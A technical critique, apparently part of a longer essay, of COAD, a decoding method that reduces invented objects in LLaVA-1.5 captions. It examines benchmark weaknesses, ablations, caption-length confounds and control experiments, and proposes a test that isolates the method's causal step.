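The rule of intervening on the model's words and conditioning on everything else needs some care when those words can reappear in a user turn. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), the enlarged crop comes back in a new user turn with a sentence that labels the region, and the model may have supplied that label when it asked for the crop. If it asked to see "the fork", the reply presents the crop as "the fork", in the part of the conversation where outside evidence normally arrives. A decoder that sorted text by speaker would treat the label as an observation, even though it is the model's own guess and only the pixels are evidence.

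## Do the measured gains come from the causal step?

COAD's captions contain far fewer invented objects than LLaVA's, but this is not strong evidence that intervening on text helps. COAD also adds an object detector, a round of finetuning and a subtraction, and any of these could be responsible for the improvement.

### What the three tests count

Tan and colleagues used three tests. The main one is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program converts each word of a caption to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to match it to one of COCO's 80 object types, so "player" counts as a person. It then compares the matches with the objects that human annotators outlined in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions. CHAIR doesn't count objects outside the 80 types, so an invented bridge doesn't affect the score. It also doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out.

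A model can score well on hallucination tests by writing very little. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" of each picture and then for "a brief description". With the second prompt, the average length of an early LLaVA's captions rose from 64 words to 91, and the share with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP's share stayed below 4%, but its captions were only about eight words long.

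Li and colleagues designed POPE's yes/no questions to avoid this problem. Its three sets of questions differ in whether the absent objects are random, common in the dataset, or often seen with objects in the picture. In each set, Tan and colleagues used six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, or 3,000 in total.

POPE is a poor test of the causal step because the model hasn't generated any text before it answers. The only earlier text is the question, which gives little evidence of the answer because half the answers are "yes". Some of the official answers are also wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked them and found most of the mistakes among the questions labelled "yes". Correcting them changed the ranking of models.

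MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions of eight types, such as counting objects or describing the whole picture. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) chose questions that made an early LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the pictures, using a list of object categories and a human answer. In a check on two models, its judgments about whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's 94% of the time. However, manual checks in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) disagreed with the benchmark's score in about 20% of cases. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

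None of the three tests can show whether "knife" caused "fork". *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) similarly criticizes current benchmarks for mainly detecting hallucinations without measuring the misleading associations behind them.

### COAD's scores

All the results are for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the CHAIR scores for COAD and some competing methods. EOS encourages the model to stop writing sooner, and OPERA penalises overconfident predictions.

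| Method | Share of object mentions that are invented | Share of captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.9% | 29.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 11.4% | 32.5% |
| *Paying More Attention to Image* | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| EOS | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| OPERA | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| COAD | 3.4% | 5.3% |

COAD is clearly ahead of LLaVA and somewhat ahead of OPERA. OPERA may even have had an advantage, because it used beam search, which keeps several candidate captions at once, while the others sampled. Rohrbach and colleagues found that beam search generally reduces invented objects.

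On POPE, COAD matches LLaVA's 89.0% accuracy for random objects and raises accuracy from 85.0% to 85.5% for common objects and from 78.8% to 79.8% for objects that often appear with those in the picture. In the last set, COAD answers "yes" to 57.7% of the questions, compared with 60.0% for LLaVA. From the published rates, I calculate that COAD gives about 49 fewer false "yes" answers and 20 fewer correct ones. A small general shift towards "no" could produce the same result without any better use of the pictures.

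On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination falls from 0.68 to 0.52, or from about 65 answers to 50. The best competing methods score 0.62, and a difference of ten answers could well be chance. The benchmark's pictures come from OpenImages, so the gain isn't specific to COCO photographs.

The largest gains, though, are for questions about attributes and counting, where the average rating rises by 1.25 points each. This is odd because Tan and colleagues say that COAD targets invented objects and that mistakes about an object's attributes are outside its scope. The average rating rises by 0.58 for questions about absent objects and falls by 0.09 for descriptions of the whole picture. The object vector records neither colours nor numbers, so something else, such as the finetuning, may have helped. With only 12 questions per type, the pattern could also be noise.

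COAD generates 10.5 tokens a second, compared with 24.4 for LLaVA, mainly because it runs two models for every token. The detector takes only about 0.1 seconds per image. Tan and colleagues point out that the two models could run in parallel on separate graphics cards. The reported timings are rough at best, since two methods that modify LLaVA's computation appear to run faster than LLaVA.

### What the ablations separate

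Tan and colleagues report two ablations, each of which removes one part of the method to see how much worse it performs. The first uses the finetuned model without subtracting the original model's scores. The second keeps the subtraction but trains and runs the finetuned model without the object vector $z$. Each table cell gives the share of object mentions that are invented, followed by the share of captions with an invented object.

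| Model | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 9.9%, 29.6% | does not apply |
| Finetuned without $z$ | not reported | 6.9%, 18.1% |
| Finetuned with $z$ | 5.4%, 10.8% | 3.4%, 5.3% |

Finetuning alone accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in faulty captions. The subtraction then halves the remaining faulty captions, so Tan and colleagues are right that finetuning isn't the whole explanation. Removing the object vector more than triples the number of captions that contain an invented object.

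But the version without $z$ still achieves 47% of the total reduction. COAD intervenes only on $z$, the detector's estimate, so nearly half of the improvement requires no intervention. Filling the empty cell would show how much of this comes from ordinary finetuning on COCO photographs.

The rest of the improvement can't be attributed to the intervention alone either, because adding $z$ changes two things. It gives the model a specialised detector's information about the picture, and it provides an estimate of the objects that doesn't depend on the text. The detector's information could improve accuracy whether or not the model also treats the text as evidence about the objects. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the general point about decoders that compare two predictions that an experiment that changes two things at once can't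 identify which one produced the result.

To isolate the effect of $\text{do}(x)$, an experiment would have to compare $P(z \mid S)$ with $P(z \mid S, x)$ while keeping the detector, the finetuning and the subtraction the same. Neither ablation does this. Tan and colleagues also don't test the effect of the noise they used in training to reduce reliance on earlier words.

### Fewer mentions, fewer mistakes

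Tan and colleagues say that COAD maintains the quality of the output, but they report neither the length of the captions nor the share of real objects that the captions mention. (Their text refers to three CHAIR metrics, but they define and report two.)

The two CHAIR scores contain a clue. Let $i$ be the share of object mentions that are invented, $s$ the share of captions with an invented object, $m$ the average number of object mentions per caption, and $h$ the average number of invented mentions in a faulty caption. The number of invented mentions per caption is then both $i\,m$ and $s\,h$, so

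$$m = \frac{s}{i}\,h$$

The ratio $s/i$ is 3.0 for LLaVA, 2.0 for the finetuned model alone and 1.6 for COAD. If faulty captions contain the same number of invented mentions under each method, COAD mentions only about half as many objects as LLaVA. For COAD to mention as many, it would need nearly twice as many invented mentions per faulty caption as LLaVA, which seems unlikely for a method that reduces hallucination.

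The published examples fit this explanation. For the nine pictures where Tan and colleagues print both captions in full, LLaVA's captions total 302 words and COAD's 148. Each COAD caption is one sentence, while LLaVA's are two or three. For one picture, LLaVA's caption mentions a bed with a laptop, a mobile phone that isn't there, a striped blanket, a suitcase and a pair of glasses. COAD's caption omits the phone, but also the blanket and the glasses. These are chosen examples, so they are weaker evidence than the ratio.

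Fewer mentions can't explain all of the gain, because the share of mentions that are invented also falls, from 9.9% to 3.4%. But this share tends to be lower for short captions, since a model usually begins with the obvious objects. In the test by Li and colleagues, LLaVA's share was 10.5% with the shorter captions and 18.8% with the longer ones. EOS, which works by stopping sooner, does about as well as COAD's finetuned model alone.

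### A detector that uses the test's categories

COAD's detector and CHAIR use the same list of object types, so COAD gets help with the same objects that CHAIR scores. Rohrbach and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a similar advantage might explain the result of their main comparison, where the captioning system that invented the fewest objects used a detector trained for COCO. They also warned that their comparison on another test set wasn't completely fair, because the detector's training data included the test pictures. Tan and colleagues don't say whether their detector was trained on any of the test photographs.

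The detector's effect is easiest to see on POPE. These F1 scores include the version without finetuning, which gets the detector's output in the prompt.

| Absent objects | LLaVA | COAD | Detector's output in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 89.0 | 89.0 | 95.4 |
| Common objects | 85.5 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Usual companions of objects present | 80.8 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

The version in the last column outperforms the full method by 4.2 to 6.4 points. POPE questions are about whether an object is present, and the detector's output already includes the probability that it is, so the model may only need to repeat the detector's answer. A simple program could do the same by answering "yes" whenever the probability is above one half. Tan and colleagues don't report how well the detector does alone, so we can't tell whether the language model adds anything.

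The full version also gains surprisingly little from the same information. For POPE, $\alpha$ is only 0.1, which makes the subtraction very weak, so the result mostly reflects the finetuned model. That model seems to make little use of its object vector to answer yes/no questions, although the ablation shows that the vector matters for captions.

COAD is therefore a useful way to add a detector to a language model, at least for pictures that suit the detector. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on other kinds of picture. But they compare COAD only with methods that change a model's internal workings or decoding, because they consider it part of the same family. A comparison with MARINE, which uses a detector without the causal derivation, would be more informative, but they don't include one.

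### Controls that undercut similar methods

Two studies tested contrastive decoding against much simpler alternatives, including greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) traced the gains on POPE to two causes unrelated to understanding images.

The first is a general shift towards "yes". On the COCO questions with random absent objects, LLaVA answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where LLaVA already said "yes" too often, the same shift lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues also tried changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. This scored 89.6% on the COCO questions.

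The other cause is the cut-off that removes improbable words before sampling. Suppose LLaVA is asked whether an image contains a mobile phone when it doesn't, and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling will sometimes produce the wrong answer. A cut-off at a tenth of the top probability (9.12%) removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, just as it would with greedy decoding.

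Bendre, Gupta and colleagues extended these tests to captions and newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). The figures are the share of captions that mention an invented object.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
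| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding wins on all three models. Yin and colleagues found the same order for LLaVA, with 21.6% for greedy decoding and 25.4% for visual contrastive decoding. (The same model scores 21.6% in one study and 50.0% in the other, so CHAIR scores from different papers aren't comparable.)

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the difference between the two runs with random Gaussian noise and kept the cut-off. LLaVA then invented objects in 51.4% of captions, fewer than with the real difference. The noise was mild, so this was probably close to sampling with only the cut-off. Even so, the result shows the real difference contributed nothing useful.

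On POPE, they added one constant to the score of "yes" on every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions, but a single number can't overfit that many questions by much. A constant contains no information about any picture, so if a method does no better, its accuracy isn't evidence that it uses the picture to correct mistakes.

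### What carries over to COAD

These results may not apply to COAD, even though it uses the same subtraction formula. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 32 times as probable. Their baseline was therefore already close to greedy decoding and had little to gain from a cut-off. In their comparison, visual contrastive decoding does worse than ordinary LLaVA, as the two critical studies would predict, while COAD does far better.

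COAD's two runs also differ in a more useful way than those of visual contrastive decoding. Only one of COAD's runs receives the detector's output, so the difference between them can contain what the detector found. In visual contrastive decoding, Bendre and colleagues found that the run with the noisy picture still contained much of the information about whether an object was present, so the subtraction largely cancelled that information. When they ranked LLaVA's "yes" answers by how strongly the method pushed against them, a wrong answer ranked above a correct one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

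Whether it does is easy to check, but Tan and colleagues don't report the check. They could measure whether the subtraction lowers the scores of invented objects more than those of real ones. Several other controls are missing too:

- **A constant for captions.** Add a fixed bonus to the finetuned model's score for ending the answer, and raise it until the captions are as short as COAD's. If they then contain as few invented objects, the subtraction has mainly shortened the captions.
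- **A constant for POPE.** Add a fixed amount to the finetuned model's score for "no", to see whether this reproduces the small gain on usual companions.
- **The wrong object vector.** Give the finetuned model the detector's output for another photograph. If most of the gain survives, it doesn't come from information about the picture.
- **Greedy decoding throughout.** Compare LLaVA, the finetuned model and COAD without any sampling.

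COAD would probably pass the wrong-vector test, because removing the vector hurt its performance so much. The caption constant is a stronger reason to doubt that the gains come from the causal step.

### The missing experiment

Passing all these controls would show only that COAD's object information and subtraction are useful. Testing the causal claim requires comparing two decoders that differ only in whether the model's own words can change its estimate of the objects.

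One approach is to pick the five objects in each picture about which the detector is least certain. These can be present or absent in 32 combinations, few enough to try all of them. The finetuned model would first need training on definite lists of objects instead of the detector's probabilities. At each step, the program would then run this model once for each of the 32 lists and average the predictions.

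The intervening decoder weights each list by its probability given the picture, $P(z \mid S)$, and keeps these weights for the whole caption. The conditioning decoder starts with the same weights. After each word, it multiplies the weight of every list by the probability that the finetuned model gave that word under that list, and rescales:

$$w_t(z) \propto P(z \mid S) \prod_{k<t} P_f(x_k \mid S, q, x_{<k}, z)$$

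Here $q$ is the prompt, $x_k$ is the $k$-th word the model has written, and $w_t(z)$ is the weight of list $z$ when the model chooses word $t$. If the model writes "knife", lists that include a fork gain weight in the conditioning decoder but not in the intervening one, as in the blurred photograph example.

Both decoders need the same 32 predictions for a given text, so neither has more information about the picture or more computing time. The first comparison should leave out the subtraction, because the original model's scores also depend on the text. Researchers should compare the decoders at equal caption length and report how many real objects each mentions.

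If the causal account is right, the intervening and conditioning decoders should perform about equally well on the first object in a caption. The intervening decoder should then do better on later objects, especially those that often appear with objects it has already mentioned. If the two perform equally well throughout, COAD's gains come from the detector, the training and the subtraction. The conditioning decoder could even outperform the intervening one if the model's earlier words preserve details of the picture that the detector missed.

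The experiment should include a newer model as well as LLaVA-1.5. Nobody seems to have published a replication of COAD or a test of it on another model, and Tan and colleagues leave broader tests to future work. Bendre and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL with greedy decoding invented objects in less than half as many captions as LLaVA did, so COAD may have less to correct in newer models.
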